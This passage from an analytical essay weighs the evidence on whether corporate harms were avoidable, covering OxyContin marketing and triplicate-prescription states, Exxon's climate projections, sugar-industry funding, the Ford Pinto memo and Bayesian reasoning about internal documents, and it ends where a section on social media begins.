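States without triplicate forms averaged 5.456 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year between 1996 and 2000. Alpert and colleagues estimate that 1.290 of those deaths were due to those states' greater exposure to OxyContin. By that estimate, the rate would otherwise have been 4.166, so the greater exposure raised deaths by about 31%.

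The estimated effect grew over time. This table gives it in extra deaths per 100,000 people a year, relative to 1991–1995. The last column adjusts for differences in population and for different trends across regions of the country.

| Period | Extra deaths | 95% confidence interval | Extra deaths after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 0.4 to 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 2.2 to 6.4 | 3.2 |
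| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 4.0 to 10.4 | 4.7 |

The effect has the same direction after the adjustment, but its size in the last period is about 40% smaller. The intervals are wide because only five states had the forms.

Alpert and colleagues compare each year from 1996 to 2017 with 1995. They conclude that if the other states had been triplicate states when OxyContin launched, they would have had 4.21 fewer overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year, a 34% reduction from their actual rate of 12.32. For deaths involving opioids, the rate would have fallen by 3.16 from 6.98, or 45%.

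### Testing the comparison

Overdose deaths in the two groups followed similar trends until 1996 and diverged soon afterwards. Alpert and colleagues checked whether something other than OxyContin could have caused the divergence. Four of the five triplicate states are among the country's largest, so the researchers compared those four with the four largest states without the forms, and the gap remained. They found a similar gap among big-city counties. In almost every case, deaths also rose more slowly in a triplicate state than in the states next to it.

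They also used synthetic control, which builds a comparison state from a weighted mix of real ones that had similar death rates before the launch, and got similar estimates. In another test, they treated other groups of five states as if those had been the ones with triplicate forms. No possible group had such slow growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

Economic despair does not appear to explain the gap. If it did, suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease should have followed the same pattern as overdoses. Both were already rising faster in the states without triplicate forms before 1996, and neither changed course at the launch the way overdoses did.

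Idaho, one of the triplicate states, fits the account less well. Its doctors took up OxyContin quickly, perhaps because the state was already replacing its forms, yet its overdose deaths grew slowly. Alpert and colleagues suggest that patients there may have been using the drug legitimately, but they have no direct evidence of this.

#### States that had just dropped the forms

Triplicate forms might have protected people independently of Purdue's marketing plan, because doctors who had worked under close scrutiny for years might have stayed cautious about all opioids. To separate this effect from that of the marketing, Alpert and colleagues looked at Indiana and Michigan, which had both ended their triplicate programmes in 1994.

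The protection seems to have depended on having the forms in 1996, when Purdue was deciding where to sell, rather than on doctors' cautious habits. In Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped the forms, doctors were still prescribing little oxycodone in 1995. But after the launch, overdose deaths there rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had the forms, not as they did in the five that still had them.

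All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, but their overdose deaths continued to grow more slowly than in other states. Alpert and colleagues attribute this to Purdue's practice of sending sales representatives to the doctors who already prescribed the most, so states that began with few prescriptions continued to get fewer visits. This is a form of path dependence, similar to the early lead in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

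#### Heroin and fentanyl

In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. Many people who misused the original turned to heroin, and dealers later mixed fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, into the heroin supply. Until 2010 the gap in opioid deaths between the two groups of states came from prescription opioids. After that, a gap in heroin deaths opened, though it was not statistically significant, and a large gap in deaths from synthetic opioids began in 2014.

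This is why the estimated effect was largest after sales of the original tablet had ended. An analyst who counted only deaths from prescription opioids, or stopped counting in 2010, would have missed much of the harm. The later deaths also had other causes, including the arrival of fentanyl, so other people could have prevented some of them even after the launch.

### Nine triplicate states or five

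The comparison by Alpert and colleagues depends on knowing which states Purdue avoided. In *A Manufactured Tragedy*, Arteaga and Barone (2023) argue that Alpert and colleagues' list of those states is wrong. Purdue's launch plan and its 1996 budget plan both refer to nine triplicate states. An email from another drug company lists nine, adding Hawaii, Indiana, Michigan and Rhode Island to the five on Alpert and colleagues' list.

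Alpert and colleagues had noticed one of these references and thought it was a mistake. It appears in a passage about pharmacists' paperwork, so they suggest Purdue may have meant every state with a paper-based monitoring system.

Arteaga and Barone found that counting nine states instead of five makes the estimated effects 15% to 54% smaller, depending on the period and the calculation. For 2011–2017, the effect with no adjustments and every state counting equally falls from 6.1 to 2.8 extra deaths per 100,000 and is no longer statistically significant. With adjustments for population and region, and with large states counting for more, it falls from 4.7 to 3.2 and remains significant.

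The longer list also affects the test of Indiana and Michigan, since it includes both. If Purdue kept its sales force away from those two states, their rapid rise in deaths would count against the idea that marketing made the difference. If Purdue treated them as ordinary markets, the test is still valid. The later payment data suggest that it did, because doctors in Indiana and Michigan received about as much OxyContin promotion as doctors in states that had never had triplicate forms. But those data begin 17 years after the launch, so they are only indirect evidence of what Purdue did in 1996.

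### Kaestner's objection

Kaestner (2023) makes the most sweeping criticism in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*. He argues that conceptual and empirical problems make the study's evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. He accepts that the drug and its marketing account for some of the increase in opioid deaths, but only as part of a broad rise in all prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012.

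He criticizes, among other claims, the study's claim that OxyContin explains 79% of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996. This figure is much more speculative than the 34%, which is based on comparing high and low levels of exposure that real states had. Calculating the 79% means extending the same relationship to an America with no OxyContin, which no state experienced.

A broad rise in prescribing is also hard to rule out. Alpert and colleagues point out that supplies of hydrocodone, another common opioid, were nearly identical in the two groups of states, while supplies of oxycodone were very different. But the forms covered oxycodone and, for most of the period, not the usual hydrocodone products. If doctors everywhere had become more willing to prescribe opioids and OxyContin had added nothing, the forms would still have limited oxycodone but not hydrocodone, producing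 the same pattern.

Timing is better evidence against Kaestner's view. If the forms had been holding back a general rise that started in 1991, the two groups of states should have begun to diverge before 1996. But among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, prescriptions for other oxycodone products did not diverge until OxyContin arrived, and then rose faster in the states without the forms. Alpert and colleagues think Purdue's campaign made doctors more comfortable with strong opioids in general.

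That would make OxyContin responsible for part of the broad rise, but it is hard to separate its share from that of other brands. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) tries to do this using states where misuse of OxyContin and of Percocet, an older oxycodone product, differed. In Colorado, about 0.6% of people had ever misused OxyContin, compared with about 9% for Percocet, so a study of OxyContin alone would miss most of the oxycodone misuse there.

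Econ Journal Watch (2023), which published Kaestner's critique, said it had given Alpert and her co-authors very little time to respond and invited them to reply in a later issue. They do not seem to have published a formal reply. But that October two of them, Evans and Lieber (2023), found in *Prescription for Disaster* that the chance of a patient with a painful condition receiving an opioid was flat until 1995 and then rose considerably. They argue that this general change in prescribing played an important role in the rise in drug deaths, which is closer to Kaestner's emphasis than the earlier study was. However, they date the change to the mid-1990s, just when Purdue was preparing to launch OxyContin, rather than to 1991.

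Cutler and Glaeser (2021), in *When Innovation Goes Wrong*, also reject the idea that growing pain and despair explain most of the increase in opioid deaths. Pain and despair were high and in many cases rising, but they rose far less than the deaths did. Cutler and Glaeser attribute the increase mainly to the supply of new and supposedly safer narcotics. This supports the general case against the drug companies but doesn't settle how much of the harm Purdue caused.

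### Evidence from cancer patients

Arteaga and Barone's natural experiment uses differences in cancer rates rather than triplicate forms. Purdue already sold MS Contin, a morphine tablet, to cancer patients. It planned to market OxyContin first to the doctors and pharmacies who treated those patients, because they were used to strong opioids, and then expand to other kinds of pain. Places with more cancer should therefore have received more OxyContin marketing, and people there without cancer should have had easier access to the drug.

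Arteaga and Barone divided the country into 590 local areas and used each area's cancer deaths from 1994 to 1996 to estimate how much of this early marketing it was likely to receive. Before OxyContin, opioid deaths had not been growing faster in areas with more cancer deaths. Afterwards, these areas received many more prescription opioids and had more opioid deaths. They estimate that increasing an area's opioid supply from the 25th percentile to the 75th raised deaths from prescription opioids by 89% and from all opioids by 39%.

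Unlike the comparison of triplicate states, this research compares areas within the same state in the same year, so differences between state laws can't explain the results. It also compares many more areas.

Places with more cancer tend to have older populations, so cancer rates are not random. If poor health in these places had caused the overdoses, deaths should have risen among older people, but they rose only among people under 55. Rates of death from strokes and similar diseases, which also reflect an area's general health, did not predict where opioid supplies would grow.

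Arteaga and Barone measure the effect of all prescription opioids, including those from companies that copied Purdue's methods, so they answer a slightly different question from Alpert and colleagues. Arteaga and Barone's work is strong evidence that marketing increased the harm, but it can't show how much less harm there would have been if Purdue alone had behaved differently. On that point, it is compatible with Kaestner's view that OxyContin was part of something broader.

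The link between cancer rates and opioid supply was at least as strong in the five triplicate states as elsewhere, which complicates the view that triplicate forms kept drug companies away. Arteaga and Barone infer that the companies promoted opioids more selectively in these states, which include some of the largest markets in the country, rather than simply avoiding them. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can do less marketing in a state and still concentrate it where cancer doctors work.

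### Whether anyone could have chosen the triplicate outcome

The 34% figure describes what would have happened if the other states had been triplicate states in 1996. That share was avoidable only if someone could have made them all triplicate states. No state legislature could choose for the others. Congress might have required triplicate forms nationally, but there is little sign that it was about to.

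The estimate might not hold if every state had adopted the forms. Purdue could neglect five states because it had 45 others to sell in. If the forms had covered the whole country, it would have had to promote OxyContin despite them, find a way round them or give up most of its expected sales. Its 1999 budget included $750,000 for a programme to influence opioid regulation in triplicate states, so it might well have fought a national rule. A comparison between states can show the effect of a rule that makes a few states less attractive to a company than the rest, but not the effect of the same rule in every state.

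The populations also differed. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* uses the same comparison to examine how different groups responded to OxyContin's launch. If some groups were more vulnerable, an average for the states without forms won't accurately predict what the forms would have done in any one of them.

Indiana and Michigan faced a more realistic choice. Both had working programmes and decided to end them in 1994, so imagining that they waited a few more years changes very little of known history. Michigan has about 10 million people. If the study's average estimate applied there, still having a triplicate programme at the launch would have prevented about 420 overdose deaths a year, or roughly 9,000 by 2017. These figures are only illustrative, and they depend on the disputed claim that Purdue treated Michigan as an ordinary market.

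Nobody in Michigan in 1994 could have known about OxyContin's marketing plan, but people there did know that prescription opioids were misused, since the forms were meant to prevent this. The forms also limited pain treatment. In California in 2001, about 42% of doctors had not requested any, so they could not prescribe drugs such as oxycodone to patients in severe pain. Alpert and colleagues did not try to measure how much pain relief OxyContin provided, so their estimate of deaths covers only one side of the decision.

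Purdue had the clearest choice. It could have promoted OxyContin everywhere as little as it did in the triplicate states, or only for cancer pain. If marketing explains the gap between the states, as Alpert and colleagues believe, the 34% is a better estimate of what Purdue could have prevented than of what state governments could have. That estimate still assumes that no competitor would have taken Purdue's place. Comparing the states can't test this assumption, because the forms that deterred Purdue in the triplicate states also applied to every rival selling a similar drug there. Arteaga and Barone describe those rivals as following Purdue into the wider pain market. This makes it less likely that one of them would have done the same thing at the same time, though one could still have done it a few years later.

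## What internal company documents can and cannot prove

Internal documents are often the best evidence of what managers knew and wanted. Purdue's documents, for example, show why the company neglected states that required triplicate prescription forms, which death statistics alone could not have shown. Campaigners and lawyers also use internal documents to argue that a harm was avoidable, but the documents are much weaker evidence for that claim.

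### How the papers reach historians

Most of these documents become public through lawsuits. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Researchers may then find them in court files or request them from public agencies. Employees leak others, as one did with Meta's internal research on teenagers. A few are already in libraries, such as the sugar industry's letters to scientists in the 1960s.

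The largest collection concerns tobacco. In 1994 an anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" mailed a box of papers from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The company responded by releasing about 4,000 more pages. Glantz (2021) recalls in *Tobacco documents* that these filled gaps in the leaked papers and made the company look even worse. Five articles in the medical journal JAMA in July 1995 and a book, *The Cigarette Papers*, were based on the two sets.

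Glantz had given the papers to his university's library. Brown & Williamson sued to get them back and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, and the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal.

Millions more documents came from a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation Documents*, the 1998 settlement required the companies to place their papers in two depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, and keep them open to the public for ten years. That same year, 46 state attorneys general and the main American cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which also required the companies to put the lawsuit documents online, although British American Tobacco did not have to.

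UCSF opened a permanent archive of tobacco industry documents in 2002. *Legacy Tobacco Documents Library*, an early guide to the archive, counted more than seven million documents with over 40 million pages, most from the 1950s or later. The UCSF Industry Documents Library later listed 14 million documents, and *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents* counts over 19 million, including papers from settlements with the e-cigarette company Juul. The university now keeps similar archives for the opioid, drug, food, chemical and fossil fuel industries.

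The tobacco papers proved that the companies deceived the public. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug", and the company wrote in a 1969 paper that "doubt is our product". Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by misleading people for decades about smoking.

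It is much harder to tell from the archive how many people would have stopped smoking if the companies had been honest. The US Surgeon General announced in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Americans smoked slightly less that year, but consumption per adult did not begin a long, steady fall until the 1970s. This suggests that information alone had a limited effect, but it isn't a clean test because the companies were attacking the science the whole time.

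### Process tracing

Process tracing means testing a causal account of a single case against evidence such as memos and minutes. The analyst sets out each step of the account, works out what evidence that step would probably have produced, and looks for it. The analyst then does the same for rival accounts.

Suppose a hypothetical company sold a solvent that damaged people's livers, and a historian wants to know whether its managers knew this by 1970. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests that a piece of evidence can provide:

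| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely | The company subscribed to a journal that had reported liver damage |
| Hoop | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is nearly ruled out | By 1970 somebody, somewhere, had noticed the damage |
| Smoking gun | The claim is nearly proved | The claim is slightly less likely | A 1969 memo on liver damage in rats carries a vice-president's initials |
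| Doubly decisive | The claim is nearly proved | The claim is nearly ruled out | A complete record exists of what managers read about the solvent |

A hoop test is named for the hoop a claim has to jump through to stay under consideration. Doubly decisive evidence is rare, but a historian can get much the same result by combining a hoop test with a smoking gun.

The same document can be nearly conclusive evidence for one claim and only weak evidence for another. We can use probability to work out how large the difference is.

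### How far a memo should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. It is simplest in odds, where a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of finding it if the claim is false.

Suppose the historian starts out 25% sure that the solvent company's managers knew of the danger. If they did know, there is perhaps a 40% chance that a memo like the one in the table would exist and survive. If they didn't know, the chance is perhaps 2%, since the vice-president might have initialled a pile of papers without reading them. The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 2, or 20. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 3 by 20 gives about 6.7 to 1, so the historian should now be about 87% sure that the managers knew.

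That result depends heavily on the 2%. If this vice-president was known to initial everything, the figure might be 10%. The likelihood ratio would then be 4, and the historian should be only 57% sure.

The four tests differ in these two chances. Here are some illustrative figures:

| Test | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Multiply the odds by this if found | Multiply by this if missing |
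|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 0.05 |

A knowable danger is only one of the five conditions for the harm to have been avoidable. The others concern the alternative and who could have chosen it. Suppose that before finding the memo, the historian gives a 60% chance that the danger was knowable and a 30% chance that the other four conditions all hold. The chance that the harm was avoidable is then 60% × 30%, or 18%.

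The memo makes it almost certain that the danger was knowable, because somebody had already seen it in rats. But it contains nothing about substitutes or competitors, so the chance that the harm was avoidable if the danger was knowable stays at 30%. The overall chance that the harm was avoidable therefore rises from 18% to 30%, a likelihood ratio of only about 2, and more memos about rats would not raise it further.

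A memo can weaken some claims that a harm was avoidable. If it shows that managers knew a solvent was causing damage and kept selling it, a louder warning from their own scientists probably would not have stopped them. A historian would then need to consider whether a different action, such as a ban, would have prevented the harm.

The size of the archive matters too. If an honest company produced one misleadingly damning document in every million, an archive of 14 million would contain about 14 of them. A damning sentence is therefore weak evidence on its own. Who wrote it, who read it and what they did next are much stronger evidence.

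### Exxon's climate projections

In 2015 journalists found internal documents in which scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned its executives about global warming since the late 1970s. The argument that followed was mostly about the documents' wording, but Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested the company's numerical projections in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*.

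The study examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by Exxon's scientists. Twelve of these contained usable projections of future temperature: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. These 12 contained 16 projections in total, 12 of which came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners.

Supran and his co-authors compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019. They counted it as accurate if the difference between the two was small enough to be due to statistical uncertainty. They also made a second comparison that allows for mistakes about future emissions, since a good climate model will give a bad forecast if its users guess wrongly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. The share of accurate projections depends on the comparison and on whether several scenarios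 in one graph count separately:

| Comparison | Every projection counted | Each graph or table counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming after allowing for emissions | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

A vague forecast passes this kind of test more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, which measure how much better a projection did than assuming no change. If the no-change forecast is wrong by 1°C and the projection by 0.3°C, the skill score is 70%. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from Exxon's own models averaged 72%. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69%. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and on one measure did worse than assuming no warming.

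On average, Exxon's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, and independent scientists predicted 0.19°C. They also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced that it had detected a human effect.

The information also reached Exxon's managers. An Exxon scientist briefed the corporation's management committee in 1977, and the company circulated a 1982 briefing widely among its managers. A 1988 memo proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in public. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not enough scientific understanding to make reasonable predictions about the climate.

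#### What critics replied

Exxon, which became ExxonMobil after a merger in 1999, responded that people who say "Exxon knew" reach the wrong conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 New York judgment that cleared it of deceiving investors. That case was about how the company accounted for the future cost of climate rules, so it has little bearing on whether Exxon misled the public about climate science.

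An ExxonMobil executive had made a more specific objection to an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes, arguing that it compared Exxon's internal research with advertisements by Mobil, a separate company until the 1999 merger. The objection is fair for the years before the merger, but many of the misleading statements cited in the 2023 paper come from the merged company. The paper also wrongly describes Raymond as the head of Mobil in 1997, when he ran Exxon.

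The researchers were not neutral either. Two of them had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has also paid for investigations of Exxon. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the results a "nail-in-the-coffin" for the company's defence. But the documents are public, so other people can repeat the calculations.

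The study's design gives better reasons for caution. Seven of the 16 projections came from a single type of model in 1985, so they are not 16 independent successes. The study also scores the projections' accuracy against temperatures up to 2019, but managers in 1982 had to decide how far to trust them without that record. Even so, every projection pointed to warming, and the company's scientists never suggested that it might not happen.

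#### What Exxon could have changed

The study's central result, that Exxon knew as much as independent scientists, hurts the company's reputation, but it also weakens the popular argument that earlier disclosure would have made a large difference. If Exxon's scientists knew no more than independent ones, publishing their memos in 1982 would have added little to what governments could already read. Some of the work was also published in scientific journals.

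A stronger counterfactual is one in which Exxon and its allies did not campaign against climate policy. To test it, historians need papers from the people the campaign was meant to influence. One example is a 2001 briefing for a US State Department official who was about to meet the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby that included Exxon. According to the briefing, President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, "in part" because of the lobby's input.

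The words "in part" matter because Kyoto would probably have failed in the Senate even if Bush had supported it. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for poorer ones. Earlier lobbying may have contributed to that vote, but we can't tell from Exxon's temperature projections whether it did.

### The sugar industry and heart disease

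The dispute over sugar involves less money and a much longer chain of effects. In 2016 Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Glantz published a study of letters from the 1960s between the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, and nutrition researchers at Harvard. The foundation had paid the researchers about $6,500 to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Their review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, blamed fat much more than sugar and did not mention the payment.

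The letters come close to proving that the industry paid for a review it expected to like. The foundation suggested the topic, supplied articles and saw drafts. Newspapers went much further, reporting that the industry had shifted the blame for heart disease from sugar to fat.

Two historians of public health replied in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (Johns and Oppenheimer, 2018) that the industry had not derailed nutrition science. A summary from Oppenheimer's university, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (CUNY School of Public Health, 2018), reports their conclusion that "there was no 'smoking gun'". By the time the foundation paid for the review, many scientists already suspected fat, and the American Heart Association had advised people to eat less saturated fat.

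The Harvard scientists' own record supports this. Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory* points out that Mark Hegsted, who co-wrote the review, published an equation in 1965 for how fats in food raise cholesterol. The Harvard group had also just finished a large study that blamed saturated fat and found that sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had helped pay for that study, even though its results reflected badly on butter. Johns and Oppenheimer think the sugar industry approached these scientists because it liked what they already believed.

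Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, defended the original research. They said the review applied a double standard by judging studies that blamed sugar more harshly than studies that blamed fat. They denied concluding that it "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy", and said they had claimed only that the industry may have a long history of influence. They also cited later work on experiments in the 1970s, in which the foundation stopped paying for research and did not publish early results unfavourable to sugar.

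In their response, Johns and Oppenheimer quoted interviews in which the same researchers dropped the caution they had shown in the journal, suggesting for example that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". This difference explains part of the disagreement.

The double standard is evidence of bias, but a reviewer who sincerely blamed fat would probably also have been hard on studies of sugar. The double standard is therefore almost as likely without the industry's money as with it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A draft that became more favorable to sugar after the foundation commented on it would be much stronger evidence of industry influence, but Kearns and her co-authors acknowledged in 2016 that they had no direct evidence that the industry wrote or changed the manuscript.

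Johns and Oppenheimer have the better argument on whether the review would have been different without the money. Kearns and colleagues have a stronger case about the research the foundation dropped, because unpublished results are missing from the record whatever the scientists believed. Even if both disputes were settled, we would not know how many people would have avoided heart disease. That depends on whether a different review would have changed official advice, whether people would have followed it, and what they would have eaten instead.

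### The Ford Pinto memo

The Pinto, a small car that Ford introduced in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In some rear-end crashes, the tank ruptured and the car caught fire. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a price on human life, showed that they would cost more than they were worth.

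Mother Jones also printed the figures from a Ford memo:

| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of changing cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million** |

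Many readers took the Ford document to mean that the company had decided to let 180 people burn to death because compensating their families would cost less than fixing the Pinto. It became one of the most famous documents in business ethics.

In 1991 Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed that this reading was largely wrong. The memo's heading makes clear that it was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales for the whole American industry, whereas only a little over two million Pintos were on the road in 1977. Ford wrote the memo in 1973 to argue against a rule proposed by the federal safety regulator, and took the $200,000 from the regulator's own figures. The memo did not mention compensation. Ford wrote it about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it can't have influenced the original design.

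*Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*, a page on Overlawyered, a blog critical of American lawsuits, recommends Schwartz's article as the best source on the case. But Schwartz did not clear Ford. He found in the trial record of a 1972 crash, which killed one person and badly burned a 13-year-old boy, that a stronger bumper, reinforcement and a smoother axle housing would together have cost about $9 a car. He thought it plausible that Ford had rejected these changes to save money, knowing that more people would die.

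A less famous document fits the original accusation better. At a meeting in April 1971, Ford managers discussed a report on fitting protective covers or linings to fuel tanks, at $4 to $8 a car. The report recommended waiting until 1976, which would save $20.9 million. This report, too, came after the launch, so it is evidence about why the danger lasted rather than why it began.

#### How dangerous the car was

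Crash statistics for the Pinto are mixed. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million Pintos, against 7.3 for small cars in general and 6.8 for all cars. The Pinto's death rate from all causes was slightly lower than the average for the smallest cars. But one analysis by Ford found that its death rate in rear-end fires, the kind of crash that made it notorious, was about 22% higher than for comparable cars.

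That last comparison is imperfect because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine at the back and its fuel tank at the front, and later Pintos, which had safer tanks.

Such statistics put a limit on the avoidable harm. *Polishing up the Pinto* also cites an official estimate from 1983 that a later federal standard for fuel systems had reduced the fatality rate by 27%, though the number of deaths was fairly small. Some of the deaths in Pintos were avoidable at low cost. The best evidence for this is Ford's crash tests and price lists, and the famous memo adds almost nothing to them. In the tests, modified prototypes stayed intact at speeds that ruptured the standard car's tank.

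People also disagree about who could have prevented the harm from the Ford Pinto. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run its crash tests, testified that top managers knew of the danger and went ahead with the car. *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (Lee and Ermann, 1999) uses original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car, and that the outcome was a routine result of different parts of the company each doing their own job. If so, replacing one ruthless executive might not have changed much, but a federal crash standard could have.

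### How the surviving record misleads

The tobacco companies looked worse as more of their papers came out, but the Pinto memo looked less incriminating once people read the rest of the record. Historians seldom have the rest of the record, so they often can't check a document against it.

Lawyers do much of the work of selecting which internal documents become public. A plaintiff's lawyers ask for papers that might help them win, and a company's lawyers hold back what they can, including confidential legal advice. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the tobacco companies had to publish the documents from the lawsuits, not everything in their files. According to *Legacy Tobacco Documents Library*, the companies also prepared the index records, so early searches depended partly on how the companies described their own papers.

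Selected material can look like several independent sources. In 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, asked the regulator to recall the Pinto. The group's *Attachments B* records that its petition relied on lawyers' reports of three deaths and four serious injuries. Mother Jones later used the group's files for its article. Copp told Schwartz that he had also been a major source for the article, and he testified against Ford in court. A reader who counted the petition, the article and the testimony as independent would multiply the odds three times for partly the same evidence.

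Quotations can also mislead by removing context. In his history of leaded petrol, Kovarik cites a confidential DuPont report stating that GM, DuPont and Standard Oil already knew about the "extremely hazardous nature" of tetraethyl lead. The passage concerns the danger to workers who made the pure compound, but on its own the phrase sounds like an admission that the companies knew leaded petrol would poison the public. In the same report, DuPont calls the precautions at Standard Oil's plant "grossly inadequate". DuPont may have been right, but its own workers had died too, and it had a motive to blame its partner.

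Companies have also learned to write less down. When federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search, he said he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail. If staff avoid writing about dangers, the absence of a memo is only weak evidence that managers didn't know about them. In the solvent example, finding no memo would normally reduce the chance that the managers knew from 25% to 17%. If the company had trained its staff to the point where managers who knew had only a 5% chance of leaving such a memo, finding none would reduce that chance only from 25% to 24%.

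Relying on internal documents makes frank companies look worse than secretive ones. Supran and colleagues studied Exxon partly because its climate research was so well documented. An oil company that never paid anyone to study the climate would have no accurate projections on file to be used against it, even if it sold just as much oil.

### Historians as expert witnesses

Lawyers on both sides often hire historians to explain old documents to juries. In lawsuits by smokers, historians working for tobacco companies have used newspapers, school textbooks and old slang such as "coffin nails" to argue that the public knew cigarettes were dangerous. Historians working for smokers have used the companies' files to show how hard the industry tried to create doubt about the dangers. Robert Proctor, who has testified for smokers, counted several dozen historians who had worked for the industry and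 only a handful on his own side.

Both groups can be right, because many people had heard that smoking was bad for them without realising how likely it was to kill them. The choice of sources still affects the verdict, since newspapers are better evidence of what people had heard, and company files are better evidence of what the industry was trying to do.

Pressure from litigation can extend to academic work outside the courtroom. Rosner and Markowitz, who wrote about the leaded petrol inquiry, have also testified against makers of lead paint. After they published a book that criticised the chemical industry, companies facing a lawsuit hired the historian Philip Scranton to attack it. The companies also subpoenaed scholars who had reviewed the manuscript for the publisher.

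Paying historians to testify can distort what a court hears even if the money doesn't change what they believe, because a lawyer can choose someone who already holds a helpful view. Johns and Oppenheimer think the sugar industry chose the Harvard scientists in a similar way. A judge or reader therefore can't learn what most historians think by counting witnesses. It is more useful to check whether each witness addresses the documents the other side relies on.

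### From "they knew" to "it would have gone otherwise"

Documents about options a company considered and dropped help most in judging whether a harm was avoidable. One of the clearest examples comes from the cigarette maker Liggett. From the 1950s to the 1970s, its scientists developed a cigarette containing palladium, a metal that helps break down some of the harmful substances in smoke. In tests on mice, the new cigarette caused far fewer tumours than ordinary ones.

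Liggett never sold it. James Mold, who led much of the research, later testified that the company's lawyers worried that advertising a safer cigarette would mean admitting that the others were dangerous. He also said he had heard that the much larger Philip Morris would "clobber" Liggett if it tried.

This is much better evidence of avoidability than a memo about the dangers of smoking, because the company had a real prototype it could have sold. But the tests involved painting tar on the skin of mice. Nobody knows whether the cigarette would have caused fewer cancers in people, or whether some smokers would have switched to it instead of quitting.

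Liggett's later break with the rest of the industry is some evidence of what one company could do. In 1996 it settled with five states and accepted limits on its advertising, and it soon admitted publicly that smoking was addictive and caused cancer. More states sued, and the other major companies settled within about two years. So even the smallest of the big cigarette makers could weaken the industry's unity. By then, however, the companies also faced leaked documents and lawsuits from several states, and neither threat existed when Liggett gave up on its palladium cigarette.

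## Social media: the methods applied to a disputed recent case

People who argue about AI probably cite social media more often than any other precedent. It is recent, and Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are major developers of both technologies. The programs that choose what each user sees are a form of AI, so the campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI in 2023. A New Mexico judge also dealt with both technologies in one August 2026 ruling, which ordered Meta to limit teenagers' time on its apps and restrict its AI chatbots, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026).

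### What the claim is

"Society got social media wrong" is too vague to test. A more precise claim is that American teenagers would have had less depression, anxiety and distress about their bodies since about 2010 if somebody had made a particular choice differently. Critics usually point to one of four choices:

| Choice | Who made it | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
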